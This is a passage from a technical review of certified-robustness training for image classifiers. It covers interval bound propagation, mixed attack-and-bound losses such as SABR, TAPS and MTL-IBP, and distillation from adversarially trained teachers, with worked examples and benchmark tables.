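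The word "completely" reconciles the two. Put the points at −2, 0 and 2, with the middle one in a different class from the others. Complete provability means that IBP must certify each point at every radius below 1, where neighbouring regions touch. The following network classifies every one of these regions correctly, for any a from 0 up to but not including 1:

f(x) = ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(−x − a) − (1 − a).

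The network's output is negative for |x| < 1 and positive for |x| > 1. On the interval [−r, r] with r > a, IBP calculates its upper bound as if both ReLUs could reach r − a at once, although at most one of them can be active for any given x. The resulting bound is 2(r − a) − (1 − a), which is negative only for r below (1 + a)/2. With a = 0, IBP certifies the middle point up to a radius of 0.5, and with a = 0.9, up to 0.95. For any fixed radius below 1, there is therefore a network that IBP can certify, as the approximation theorem guarantees. But no single value of a works for all of these radii, and at a = 1 the network outputs zero on the whole middle region. Mirman and colleagues show that no other network design avoids this limitation.

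The other theorem applies even when there are gaps between the regions, but only to networks with one hidden layer. If the points lie two apart and their labels alternate, IBP cannot certify any such network at radius r on ⌈2/r⌉ + 5 or more points. At r = 0.5 this rules out certification on nine or more points, even though neighbouring regions are one unit apart. Deeper networks can be certified on these points. Some continuous function equals 1 on the regions of one class and −1 on those of the other, and the approximation theorem with a tolerance of 0.5 then gives a network whose interval bounds have the right sign on every region.

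Mirman and colleagues seem to go too far in offering their results as an explanation for the gap between certified and standard accuracy on CIFAR-10. Image benchmarks fix the radius in advance and use deep networks, so neither impossibility theorem limits certified accuracy there as long as the regions of different classes do not touch. The existence theorem is also a poor guide to practice, because it does not show that gradient descent will find the network or that the network will be of manageable size. Mirman and colleagues themselves cite a result that converting an arbitrary network into a form suited to interval analysis is NP-hard.

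## Training on a mixture of attacks and bounds

IBP training makes networks easy to certify but lowers their natural accuracy, while adversarially trained networks stay accurate but are almost impossible to certify. Many newer methods train on a loss between the IBP and adversarial losses. The resulting networks are often too hard to certify with fast bounds, so branch and bound has to find many of the proofs after training.

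### Why a loss in between can help

Computing the true worst-case loss for every training image takes far too long, so training has to rely on an underestimate from an attack or an overestimate from IBP.

*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) analyses how the overestimate affects a network. Suppose IBP gives the margin against class i an interval with centre μ_i and half-width r_i. If IBP fails to certify the input, the certified loss lies between the largest value of r_i − μ_i and that value plus ln n, where n is the number of classes. Training can lower the loss by raising the centres, which favours correct predictions, or by narrowing the intervals. The wider the intervals, the more training can lower the loss by narrowing them, even if the network loses useful features, an effect researchers call over-regularisation.

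An attack's loss has no term for the width of the bounds, so adversarial training does nothing to keep them tight. A mixed loss still penalizes wide bounds, but less than a loss computed from the bounds alone, so the network is less constrained and can be more accurate.

### COLT and attacks on hidden layers

*Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunovic and Vechev, 2020) combines a verifier and an attacker in the same training loop. Its method, COLT (convex layerwise adversarial training), computes a convex relaxation of the values that a hidden layer can take. An attack then searches the relaxation for a point that makes verification fail. Such a point, called a latent adversarial example, need not correspond to any real input, because the relaxation also contains combinations of values that the network can't produce.

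COLT's relaxations are zonotopes, which represent each neuron as a linear function of shared variables and so keep some of the correlations that IBP discards. The first stage of training attacks the input image, as in ordinary adversarial training, and later stages move the attack deeper into the network, layer by layer. At each stage, training updates only the layers after the attack point. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, COLT reached a certified accuracy of 60.5% and a natural accuracy of 78.4%, compared with 54.0% and 71.5% for the best concurrent results.

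*Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) traces COLT's main weakness to this staging. No gradient flows from the latent attack back to the layers that produced the relaxation, so training never adjusts those layers to tighten it and only makes the later layers tolerate its errors. Bound propagation is therefore ineffective on the trained network, so Balunovic and Vechev certified it with mixed-integer programming, which takes far more computation. Training is also slow, taking almost two days for a four-layer network.

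*Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) reports that when the relaxation is loose, strong latent adversarial examples are easy to find and lie far from the relaxation's boundary. Lowering the loss at these points therefore does not guarantee a tighter relaxation, so the paper's method, AdvIBP, trains on a bound-based loss as well as the latent attack.

### SABR and the small box

SABR (small adversarial bounding regions), the method that Müller and colleagues propose, keeps plain IBP but applies it to a much smaller box. The box ratio λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size. For each training image, SABR works as follows:

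1. Run a PGD attack over the whole region and keep the point x* with the highest loss.
2. Clip each coordinate of x* to within (1 − λ)ε of the original image x₀. This gives a centre x′ around which a box of radius λε fits inside the region.
3. Run IBP on that small box and compute the certified loss from its margin bounds.

The training loss is therefore

L_SABR = L_IBP(x′, λε),

where L_IBP(x, r) is the certified loss for a box of radius r around x. With λ = 1 this is ordinary IBP training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training. For a fixed attack point, each small box contains all the smaller ones, so the loss never falls as λ rises.

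In the running example, m(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.25 on [−1, 1] with λ = 0.2, an attack that ends at x = −1 gives a clipped centre of −0.8 and a small box of [−1, −0.6]. Both neurons are inactive there, so IBP returns the margin of 0.25 exactly, and the SABR loss is 0.58. This equals the true worst-case loss, while IBP on the full interval gives a loss of 0.83.

But an attack that starts at x = 1 cannot move, because the margin is constant for x above 0.5 and its gradient is zero. The small box is then [0.6, 1], IBP returns a lower bound of 0.35, and the loss is 0.53, which is below the true worst-case loss. Lowering the network's final constant from 0.25 to −0.05 reduces the bound on the small box to 0.05. The bound is still positive, even though the network misclassifies every x ≤ 0, including the unperturbed input.

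A SABR loss near zero therefore does not prove that the network is robust across the whole region. IBP's bounds are valid on the small box, but adversarial examples may lie outside it. For a CIFAR-10 image with λ = 0.1, the small box fills only 10⁻³⁰⁷² of the region's volume. Müller and colleagues state that SABR generally does not give a sound bound on the loss. A guarantee requires running a verifier on the full region after training.

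Shrinking the box shrinks the intervals more than proportionally. A linear layer scales an interval's half-width by a constant factor, which Müller and colleagues measured at between 10 and 100 for most layers. In trained networks, however, more ReLUs are inactive than active, and Müller and colleagues prove that in this case the average output width of a ReLU grows faster than linearly with the input width. For example, if a ReLU's input interval is centred at −0.5, its output interval is [0, 0.5] when the input half-width is 1, but its output is exactly zero when the half-width is 0.5.

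Even this was too much regularisation on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. In that setting, SABR also shrinks the output box of every ReLU by a constant, according to Mao and colleagues' benchmark paper.

### TAPS and the gradient connector

TAPS (training via adversarial propagation through subnetworks), the method in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, divides the network by depth. The early layers form a feature extractor and the later ones a classifier. IBP carries the full region through the extractor and produces a box [l, u] of possible hidden values. For every wrong class i, a PGD attack then searches this box for the point with the smallest margin m̂_i, and the loss is

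L_TAPS = ln(1 + Σ exp(−m̂_i)).

The latent box is too large, which raises the loss, but the attack may miss the worst point in the box, which lowers the loss.

Both errors appear in the running example if the network is split just before its two ReLUs. IBP then bounds z₁ = x by [−1, 1] and z₂ = x − 0.5 by [−1.5, 0.5], and the attack searches this box as if z₁ and z₂ could vary independently. The smallest margin in the box is −0.25, where z₁ ≤ 0 and z₂ = 0.5. An attack that starts with z₂ below zero gets no gradient through the second ReLU and stops at a margin of 0.25, which is the network's true minimum in this example. If z₂ starts above zero, the attack reaches −0.25 and TAPS returns the same loss as IBP. The two errors therefore cancel on average, but not necessarily for a particular image.

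To train both parts together, TAPS needs to know how the attack point ẑ moves when the box changes. PGD does not give a useful derivative for this, so Mao and colleagues define one, which they call the gradient connector. For coordinate j and its lower bound,

∂ẑ_j/∂l_j = max(0, 1 − (ẑ_j − l_j) / (c(u_j − l_j))),

and the rule for the upper bound is the mirror image. A change in one coordinate's bounds has no effect on the other coordinates of ẑ. This independence is exact for a one-step attack, apart from the starting point, and an approximation for longer ones.

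The constant c sets how close ẑ_j must be to a bound for its derivative with respect to that bound to be nonzero. Suppose the interval is [0, 1] and the attack point is at 0.1. With c = 0, the derivative is zero for both bounds because the point touches neither, so the extractor receives no gradient. With c = 1, it is 0.9 for the lower bound and 0.1 for the upper, even though the upper bound is far away. Mao and colleagues use c = 0.5, which gives 0.8 for the lower bound and 0 for the upper. Among the values they tried, this one also gave the highest share of test images on which every latent attack failed.

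Using a separate attack for each class also matters. A single attack on the cross-entropy loss can end at a point where all margins are positive, even if other points in the box have a negative margin against some class. On MNIST at 0.3, with one ReLU layer in the classifier, training with a single attack collapsed to a natural accuracy of 31.47%, compared with 97.94% for separate attacks. With three or six ReLU layers, certified accuracy differed by at most 0.3 points, so the extra attacks mainly protect against collapse.

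TAPS does not train on L_TAPS alone. Its objective is the product L_TAPS · L_IBP, which is small if either factor is small, so images that IBP can already handle add little to it. The gradient of a product has two terms, and TAPS weights them unequally:

2a · L_IBP · ∇L_TAPS + (2 − 2a) · L_TAPS · ∇L_IBP.

The usual setting is a = 5/6, which gives the TAPS term five times the weight of the IBP term.

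STAPS combines TAPS with SABR. Interval widths grow with depth whatever the size of the starting box, so SABR must compromise between regularising the early layers too little and the later ones too much. TAPS reduces regularisation only in the later layers. STAPS passes SABR's small box through the extractor, then runs the latent attacks, and it replaces the IBP factor in the product with the SABR loss. Mao and colleagues supported this design by measuring the gap between IBP and latent attacks on the later layers. The gap was much smaller for SABR-trained networks than for those trained with TAPS or STAPS, which suggests that SABR still constrains these layers heavily.

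The tuned settings use more bounding at the larger radius. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, TAPS leaves five ReLU layers to the attack and STAPS uses a box ratio of 0.1. At 8/255, TAPS leaves only one ReLU layer to the attack and STAPS raises the ratio to 0.7.

These methods require a lot of computation. TAPS training took 39 hours on one graphics card for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and STAPS took ten days on TinyImageNet, where each image has 199 wrong classes to attack. Weaker attacks could save some of this time. On MNIST at 0.3, TAPS with a single attack step certified 93.36% of images, compared with 93.62% for 20 steps and 93.15% for IBP training.

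### Weighted combinations of the two losses

A much simpler option is to attack the input, run IBP on the full region and take a weighted average of the two results. De Palma and colleagues proposed three such losses in 2024. Let m_adv be the margins at the attack point and m_IBP the lower bounds from IBP. L(m) is the cross-entropy loss for margins m, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the bounds.

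- CC-IBP (CC for convex combination) averages the margins: L((1 − α)·m_adv + α·m_IBP).
- MTL-IBP (MTL for multi-task learning) averages the losses: (1 − α)·L(m_adv) + α·L(m_IBP).
- Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the losses: L(m_adv)^(1−α) · L(m_IBP)^α.

All three losses equal the attack's loss at α = 0 and IBP's loss at α = 1, and they rise continuously in between. De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if adjusting a single parameter can take it all the way from a lower bound on the worst-case loss to an upper bound. SABR is also expressive when its attack point stays fixed, with λ as the parameter.

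Suppose a two-class network has an adversarial margin of 1 and an IBP margin of −3. The adversarial loss is ln(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.31 and the IBP loss is ln(1 + e³) ≈ 3.05. With α = 0.1, CC-IBP averages the margins to 0.9 · 1 − 0.1 · 3 = 0.6 and then computes the loss ln(1 + e^−0.6) ≈ 0.44. MTL-IBP gives 0.9 · 0.31 + 0.1 · 3.05 ≈ 0.59, and Exp-IBP gives 0.31^0.9 · 3.05^0.1 ≈ 0.39.

In the previous section, a certified loss below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 guaranteed that IBP certifies the input. All three mixed losses here are below that value, yet the IBP margin is −3. The guarantee does not hold for these losses because 90% of the weight is on an attack.

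The MTL-IBP loss is never lower than the CC-IBP loss for the same network, attack point and α, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the margins, and a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function's values. It is also never lower than the Exp-IBP loss, because a weighted geometric mean cannot exceed the arithmetic mean with the same weights. With two classes, the Exp-IBP loss is always the lowest of the three, but with more classes it can exceed the CC-IBP loss.

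Equal values of α therefore give different amounts of regularisation. The table shows how fast each loss in the example falls as one of the margins rises, which determines how strongly training increases that margin.

| Loss | Value | Push on the adversarial margin | Push on the IBP margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.035 |
| Exp-IBP | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.012 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.095 |

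MTL-IBP pushes on the IBP margin almost eight times as hard as Exp-IBP. A fair comparison has to tune α separately for each loss.

If the true smallest margin in the example were 0.5, the worst-case loss would be 0.47. CC-IBP would match this loss at α = 0.125, MTL-IBP at about 0.06 and Exp-IBP at about 0.18. Every input has such a value of α, provided the attack stays inside the box. But the value varies between inputs and is unknown during training, so a single α for the whole dataset can match the worst-case losses only roughly.

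In practice, the lower end of the range is not always a true lower bound. Mao and colleagues note that on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP uses a larger radius for its attack than for its bounds. The attack can therefore find a point outside the region the bounds cover, where the loss is higher than anywhere inside it.

### How close the losses come to the worst case

Mao and colleagues measured the approximation errors in the TAPS paper. They used a small convolutional network, CNN3, on MNIST, because a mixed-integer solver can compute its exact worst-case loss for every test image. IBP overestimated the loss on every image. SABR's mean error was about a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was a fifth of SABR's, with much less variation between images. On a TAPS-trained network, TAPS also had the smallest mean absolute error, so its low mean error is not due only to large positive and negative errors cancelling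 out.

De Palma and colleagues varied α in all three of their losses and found that the best approximation of the worst-case loss does not necessarily give the best trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They did find expressivity, the ability to choose any point in the range, essential. Of the three methods in the TAPS paper's CNN3 comparison, those with smaller approximation error had higher certified accuracy, but later results support De Palma and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, TAPS has a lower certified accuracy than SABR in Mao and colleagues' retuned benchmark, although SABR's loss is the cruder approximation.

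A likely reason is that the training loss must both estimate the worst-case loss under attack and keep the network simple enough to verify. A perfect estimate of the worst-case loss would do only the first. It would not distinguish between two equally robust networks, even if a verifier needed a second for one and more than a year for the other.

Mao and colleagues varied the weight of the TAPS term relative to the IBP term on MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3, which separates the two effects. Accuracies are percentages, and the last column gives the average certification time per image.

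| Training | Natural | Adversarial | Certified | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP loss only | 97.6 | 93.37 | 93.15 | 2.3 |
| weight 1 | 97.86 | 93.80 | 93.36 | 4.5 |
| weight 5 | 97.94 | 94.01 | 93.62 | 6.9 |
| weight 10 | 98.25 | 94.43 | 93.02 | 15.7 |
| weight 15 | 98.53 | 95.00 | 91.55 | 42.8 |
| weight 20 | 98.75 | 94.33 | 82.67 | 73.7 |
| TAPS loss only | 98.5 | 94.50 | 17.50 | 817.1 |

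Adversarial accuracy stays within two points throughout, so the networks are probably about equally robust. Certified accuracy peaks at a weight of 5, then falls sharply as proofs take longer to find. The last three rows cover only the images that the verifier could process in two days (about 200 for the final row), but the drop from 93% to 17.5% is far too large to be a sampling effect. The drop also supports the warning in *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* that latent attacks alone do not tighten the bounds.

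On TinyImageNet, certified accuracy changes little over the same sweep. It rises from 19.72% with IBP alone to 20.89% at a weight of 10, then falls to 20.44% at 20. A single weight therefore seems unlikely to be best for all datasets.

The training loss is no longer a certificate, which also makes it harder to pick the best network during tuning. Running a complete verifier on every candidate would take too long. Mao and colleagues instead use the share of images on which all latent attacks fail, which they call TAPS accuracy. Its correlation with certified accuracy across their networks was 0.91 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10. MTL-IBP has no comparable built-in measure.

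### What branch and bound adds

Moving the split in TAPS also varies the mixture. With no ReLU layers in the classifier, TAPS is IBP training. As more ReLU layers move into the classifier, attacks replace bounds. Mao and colleagues trained a CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at each split position and certified every network twice, with IBP and with MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier with multi-neuron constraints. All figures are percentages.

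| ReLU layers in the classifier | 2/255: natural | IBP | MN-BaB | 8/255: natural | IBP | MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.27 | 53.54 | 56.14 | 48.15 | 34.26 | 34.60 |
| 1 | 70.10 | 41.86 | 57.48 | 49.76 | 32.92 | 35.10 |
| 2 | 70.74 | 40.24 | 57.39 | 47.28 | 28.94 | 33.12 |
| 3 | 71.88 | 34.41 | 58.23 | 48.76 | 29.14 | 33.12 |
| 4 | 72.45 | 31.88 | 59.47 | 50.19 | 29.14 | 34.35 |
| 5 | 75.09 | 24.36 | 61.56 | 50.20 | 28.83 | 33.72 |
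| 6 | 75.40 | 24.90 | 61.11 | 51.03 | 29.97 | 34.44 |

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, which training method looks best depends on the verifier. With IBP as the only verifier, certified accuracy falls by more than half as attacks replace bounds in training, and plain IBP training is clearly best. With MN-BaB, certified accuracy rises by 5.4 points as attacks replace bounds, and natural accuracy rises by almost eight. MN-BaB, the stronger verifier, adds 2.6 points of certified accuracy on the IBP-trained network and 37.2 points on the network with five ReLU layers in the classifier.

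The two ways of raising certified accuracy therefore depend on each other. Mixed training would mostly produce networks that nobody could certify without branch and bound. Branch and bound in turn has little to add without mixed training. On the IBP-trained network, MN-BaB could raise certified accuracy by at most 0.18 points, because attacks already succeed on all the other uncertified images that the network classifies correctly.

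MNIST at 0.1 is an even more extreme case. With four ReLU layers in the classifier, IBP certifies 4.75% of images and MN-BaB certifies 98.03%. But the pattern is uneven, as IBP certifies 81.89% with six ReLU layers. The sweep has one network per position, so some of this may be chance.

The gains are much smaller at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. MN-BaB adds at most 5.2 points on any of the networks, and its best result, 35.10%, is only half a point above that of IBP training. With more than one ReLU layer in the classifier, certified accuracy is lower than with pure IBP training. Adversarial accuracy also drops, from 35.29% with one ReLU layer to 33.54% with two, so verification is not the main obstacle.

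Mao and colleagues suspect an optimisation problem and tested this by also evaluating each network's TAPS accuracy at split positions it had not trained with. If training had worked, each network should have had the highest accuracy of all the networks at its own training position. Instead, the network trained with one ReLU layer in the classifier was best at every position. Training with the less regularised losses therefore failed to find better weights, even when measured at the split positions used in training. They also suggest that the IBP factor in the product may start to dominate at this radius.

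MN-BaB improves on IBP through both splitting and tighter relaxations. On the benchmark's MTL-IBP network at 2/255, its lead over IBP is 63.8 points, of which linear bounds without splitting account for 22.7. The other 41.1 come from MN-BaB's multi-neuron constraints, optimised bounds and splits together. On Ferrari and colleagues' ResNet6-A, splitting added 16 points and multi-neuron constraints added nine. That network had only adversarial training, so the proportions may differ for MTL-IBP, but splitting probably accounts for a large part of the 41 points.

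Certifying the CIFAR-10 test set at 2/255 took 46 hours for the TAPS network and more than four and a half days for the STAPS network. At 8/255, where the training relies more on bounds, certification took about seven and a half hours for TAPS and 22 hours for STAPS.

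## Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Mixed losses still leave a large gap in natural accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-IBP, which averages the margins from an attack and from IBP, reaches about 80%, while the same architecture reaches 88% with adversarial training alone. De Palma tries to recover some of the difference through knowledge distillation, which trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Distillation usually transfers the abilities of a large network to a smaller one, but earlier work found that it can also help between networks of the same size. Here the teacher is the adversarially trained network, and both networks are CNN7s. The student trains on a certified loss plus a term that pulls its internal features towards the teacher's.

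### The distance between features

The features are the outputs of the last hidden layer, 512 numbers in CNN7, and a single affine layer turns them into class scores. Let h(x) be the student's features and t(x) the teacher's. The worst-case feature distance at an image x₀ is

R = max over x in the box of ‖h(x) − t(x₀)‖²,

where ‖·‖² adds up the squared differences over all features. Only the student's input varies, and the teacher always receives the unperturbed image. Finding this maximum is a non-convex problem, so De Palma bounds it from both sides:

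- The lower bound is the distance at the attack point, ‖h(x_adv) − t(x₀)‖². CC-IBP needs this point anyway.
- The upper bound uses the IBP interval [l_j, u_j] of each student feature. It is the sum over j of max((l_j − t_j)², (u_j − t_j)²).

In the running example, m(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.25 on [−1, 1], the features are a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x − 0.5). Suppose the teacher's features at x₀ = 0 are 1 and 0. The true distance reaches its maximum of 1 when x ≤ 0, where a = b = 0. An attack that ends at x = −1 finds this maximum. IBP also allows a = 0 together with b = 0.5, which no input produces, so its upper bound is 1.25.

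CC-Dist, the resulting training method, moves between the two bounds by shrinking each interval towards the feature's value at the attack point:

l_j(α) = (1 − α)·h_j(x_adv) + α·l_j  and  u_j(α) = (1 − α)·h_j(x_adv) + α·u_j.

Putting these into the upper-bound formula gives a distance R_α. At α = 0 the intervals collapse to points and R_α is the lower bound, while at α = 1 it is the upper bound. It never falls as α rises, because the intervals only get wider. The full loss is

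L_CC-Dist = L_CC-IBP(α) + β·R_α,

with β = 5/512 for CNN7, or five times the average squared distance per feature.

The same α appears in both terms because the last layer is affine. De Palma proves that passing the shrunken intervals through that layer gives the averaged margins that CC-IBP trains on. In the example with α = 0.1, the intervals are [0, 0.1] for a and [0, 0.05] for b, so the lowest margin is 0 − 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.20. CC-IBP's average is 0.9 · 0.25 + 0.1 · (−0.25), which is also 0.20. Both terms therefore act on the same set of feature values, and as α grows, they depend less on the attacked image and more on the IBP bounds.

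### Gains over certified training alone

De Palma ran the baseline with the same code, setting β = 0. The table gives means in percent over six runs, with 95% confidence intervals. ImageNet64 consists of ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, in 1,000 classes. The adversarial column uses AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

| Setting | Method | Natural | Adversarial | Certified |
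|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.83 ± 0.29 | 69.03 ± 0.31 | 63.51 ± 0.25 |
| | CC-Dist | 81.59 ± 0.15 | 70.62 ± 0.17 | 64.43 ± 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP | 54.13 ± 0.32 | 36.06 ± 0.42 | 34.89 ± 0.39 |
| | CC-Dist | 55.18 ± 0.25 | 36.40 ± 0.35 | 35.05 ± 0.50 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 41.31 ± 0.40 | 30.00 ± 0.25 | 26.45 ± 0.24 |
| | CC-Dist | 43.86 ± 0.21 | 32.30 ± 0.07 | 27.61 ± 0.21 |
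| ImageNet64, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 26.41 ± 0.95 | 16.75 ± 0.52 | 13.56 ± 0.15 |
| | CC-Dist | 28.62 ± 0.94 | 18.35 ± 0.69 | 14.12 ± 0.19 |

Except at 8/255, all three accuracies rise and none of the intervals overlap. At 8/255 only natural accuracy clearly improves.

The comparison slightly favours CC-Dist. Both methods were tuned on the evaluation images, as is common in this field, but CC-Dist had an extra choice to tune because De Palma picked each teacher by how well its student performed. The two methods also use different values of α on TinyImageNet, but this does not explain the gain. A single CC-Dist run with the baseline's α reached 44.08% natural and 27.40% certified accuracy, still well above the baseline.

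Certified accuracy rises by less than adversarial accuracy in every setting. The undecided share grows from 5.5% to 6.2% at 2/255 and from 3.6% to 4.7% on TinyImageNet, so the distilled networks resist more attacks but are slightly harder to verify. Estimated verification time also grows, from about 20 hours to 30 at 2/255 and from 45 hours to 77 on TinyImageNet. Training a teacher takes under 40 minutes for CIFAR-10, but on TinyImageNet the teacher's longer schedule raises total training time by almost 70%.

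The same idea works with other certified losses. SABR-Dist computes the upper bound on SABR's small box, reusing the IBP bounds that SABR already needs. MTL-Dist adds R_α to the MTL-IBP loss. IBP-R-Dist uses only the attack-based lower bound, since IBP-R combines adversarial training with a penalty on unstable neurons. These results are means over four runs:

| Setting | Base method | Natural, without → with teacher | Certified, without → with teacher |
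|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 79.38 → 81.22 | 63.54 → 64.33 |
| | MTL-IBP | 79.87 → 81.69 | 63.21 → 64.09 |
| | IBP-R | 79.55 → 80.96 | 60.84 → 61.74 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.34 → 53.14 | 35.16 → 35.11 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.22 → 54.86 | 35.06 → 34.95 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 41.13 → 43.92 | 26.46 → 27.31 |
| | MTL-IBP | 41.20 → 43.85 | 26.37 → 27.26 |
| | IBP-R | 41.10 → 44.19 | 25.95 → 27.02 |

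At perturbation radii other than 8/255, every gain in natural accuracy falls outside the confidence intervals. For certified accuracy, only the two MTL-IBP gains do, but all six certified accuracy gains are between 0.8 and 1.1 points, and such similar gains would be unlikely if distillation had no effect. At 8/255, none of the differences falls outside the confidence intervals.

### Teacher and student

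Like other adversarially trained networks, the teachers are very hard to certify. The table compares them with the students from the first CC-Dist run. Values are percentages, and the certified column covers only the first 500 test images.

| Setting | Network | Natural | Adversarial | Certified, first 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | teacher | 88.23 | 73.26 | 1.2 |
| | student | 81.55 | 70.71 | 64.4 |
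| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | teacher | 78.16 | 41.62 | 0.0 |
| | student | 55.13 | 36.80 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | teacher | 47.18 | 34.17 | 17.4 |
| | student | 43.78 | 32.30 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | teacher | 40.30 | 25.34 | 0.0 |
| | student | 28.17 | 17.87 | 5.6 |

The certified column can't be compared with the other two, because only those two cover the full test sets. On TinyImageNet the student's certified figure is higher than its adversarial one, which would be impossible on the same images. On ImageNet64 the student certifies 5.6% of the first 500 images but 13.96% of the whole set. The teacher's and student's certified figures are comparable, though, because they come from the same images, and the student's is far higher in every case.

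### What the student needs from the teacher

De Palma changed parts of the method one at a time on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, adjusting β for several variants. Each row shows the results of a single run, in percent.

| Version | Natural | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| CC-Dist | 81.55 | 64.60 |
| Student features from the unperturbed image | 81.52 | 64.50 |
| Attack-based lower bound only | 81.74 | 64.22 |
| Teacher features from the attacked image | 81.39 | 64.15 |
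| IBP upper bound only | 79.84 | 63.93 |
| Class scores in place of features | 80.61 | 63.65 |
| Features from one layer earlier | 80.84 | 63.11 |
| Naturally trained teacher | 81.48 | 62.52 |
| No teacher (CC-IBP) | 79.51 | 63.50 |

The top four rows are too close to rank from single runs. Matching features on the unperturbed image alone does about as well as using the worst-case distance that motivates the construction, so that distance may not matter much at this radius. The classification term already contains an attack and bounds, and these may supply enough robustness. At 8/255, where α is larger, using only the upper bound did better than using only the lower one, but by less than 0.3 points.

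The teacher's robustness matters much more. With a naturally trained teacher, natural accuracy is almost the same, but certified accuracy is one point lower than with no teacher.

A more accurate teacher doesn't always produce a better student. On TinyImageNet, a residual network, PreActResNet18, reached 50.90% natural accuracy as a teacher, but its CNN7 student reached only 43.03% natural and 26.09% certified accuracy, compared with 44.08% and 27.40% for the student of a CNN7 teacher. The residual teacher trained for 30 epochs and the CNN7 teacher for 100, so the difference may not be due to architecture. Distillation helped when teacher and student were both residual networks.

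Raising the distillation weight β at 2/255 steadily increases natural and adversarial accuracy. Certified accuracy peaks at an intermediate weight, which is lower with fast incomplete verifiers than with branch and bound. Raising the weight therefore has much the same effect as lowering α in CC-IBP. At 8/255, only intermediate weights improve natural accuracy.

### Matching class probabilities

The poor result for class scores has not gone unchallenged. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, propose AD-CERT, which trains on

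(1 − α)·KL(p_T(x₀) ‖ p_S(x_adv)) + α·L_IBP.

Here p_T and p_S are the class probabilities of the teacher and the student, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree. The formula is MTL-IBP with the attack loss replaced by the KL term. For a fixed attack point, the gradient of this term equals that of adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the margin between the correct class's logit and the others grows, but with the teacher's probabilities it is lowest at a finite margin. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 and another class 0.1, the target margin between them is ln 8 ≈ 2.1.

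De Palma's class-score variant is a different loss. It keeps the ordinary CC-IBP term and adds a divergence that also involves the IBP bounds, so its weak result does not rule out AD-CERT. Melis and colleagues reran CC-Dist in Mao and colleagues' benchmark code, with the same teacher and verifier for both methods:

| Setting | Method | Natural | Adversarial | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 68.38 | 65.20 |
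| | CC-Dist | 81.04 | 69.97 | 59.80 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.49 | 36.46 | 35.60 |
| | CC-Dist | 54.32 | 35.69 | 34.55 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 41.38 | 30.68 | 27.68 |
| | CC-Dist | 43.79 | 32.66 | 23.57 |

At 2/255, the rerun of CC-Dist comes within a point of De Palma's natural and adversarial accuracy, but its certified accuracy is almost five points lower. The rerun network is about as robust as the original but harder to verify, and verification leaves about 10% of images undecided. Melis and colleagues used the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT and acknowledge that tuning CC-Dist and its teacher could narrow the gap. Because α and the weight penalty match De Palma's, they name the teacher as the main remaining difference. Their test with four teachers covers only 8/255, where CC-Dist's certified accuracy ranged from 33.75% to 34.81%, so it is still unknown whether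 a different teacher could lower certified accuracy by five points at 2/255. De Palma's gains are well supported within one training setup, but the rerun suggests that they depend on its details.

### Why the gain shrinks at 8/255

De Palma attributes the weaker effect at 8/255 to the greater difference between teacher and student. This explanation partly fits the results. At 2/255, the teacher's natural accuracy is 8.4 points above the CC-IBP average, and distillation closes about a fifth of that gap. At 8/255, it closes about 4% of a 24-point gap. But on ImageNet64, certified accuracy improves even though the teacher leads by almost 14 points.

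The mixing weight may be a better explanation. CC-Dist uses α = 0.5 at 8/255, compared with 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.005 on the two larger datasets. At 8/255, half of each training margin therefore comes from IBP, and the student needs features with tight interval bounds. The teacher was not trained under this constraint, so the student probably cannot match many of its features. For an interval with centre c and half-width r, a feature also contributes (|c − t| + r)² to the distillation term R_α, and r is proportional to α. At a large α, much of this term may therefore penalise wide intervals, which the student's training loss already does.

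Part of the problem may be specific to feature matching. Melis and colleagues also trained students without IBP terms. At 8/255, feature matching left adversarial accuracy five points below the teacher's 42.48%, while probability matching left it less than one point below. At 2/255, both students slightly exceeded their teacher. Over three runs at 8/255, AD-CERT averaged 35.78% certified accuracy, compared with 34.68% for CC-Dist and 35.05% for MTL-IBP, though MTL-IBP's results varied by almost a point.

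De Palma also suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at this radius. SortNet, an architecture whose outputs can never change by more than the largest change to any input coordinate, certifies 40.39% of images with a natural accuracy of 54.84%. CC-Dist has about the same natural accuracy but certifies almost five percentage points fewer images, and AD-CERT narrows that gap only slightly.

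## Splitting the input region during training

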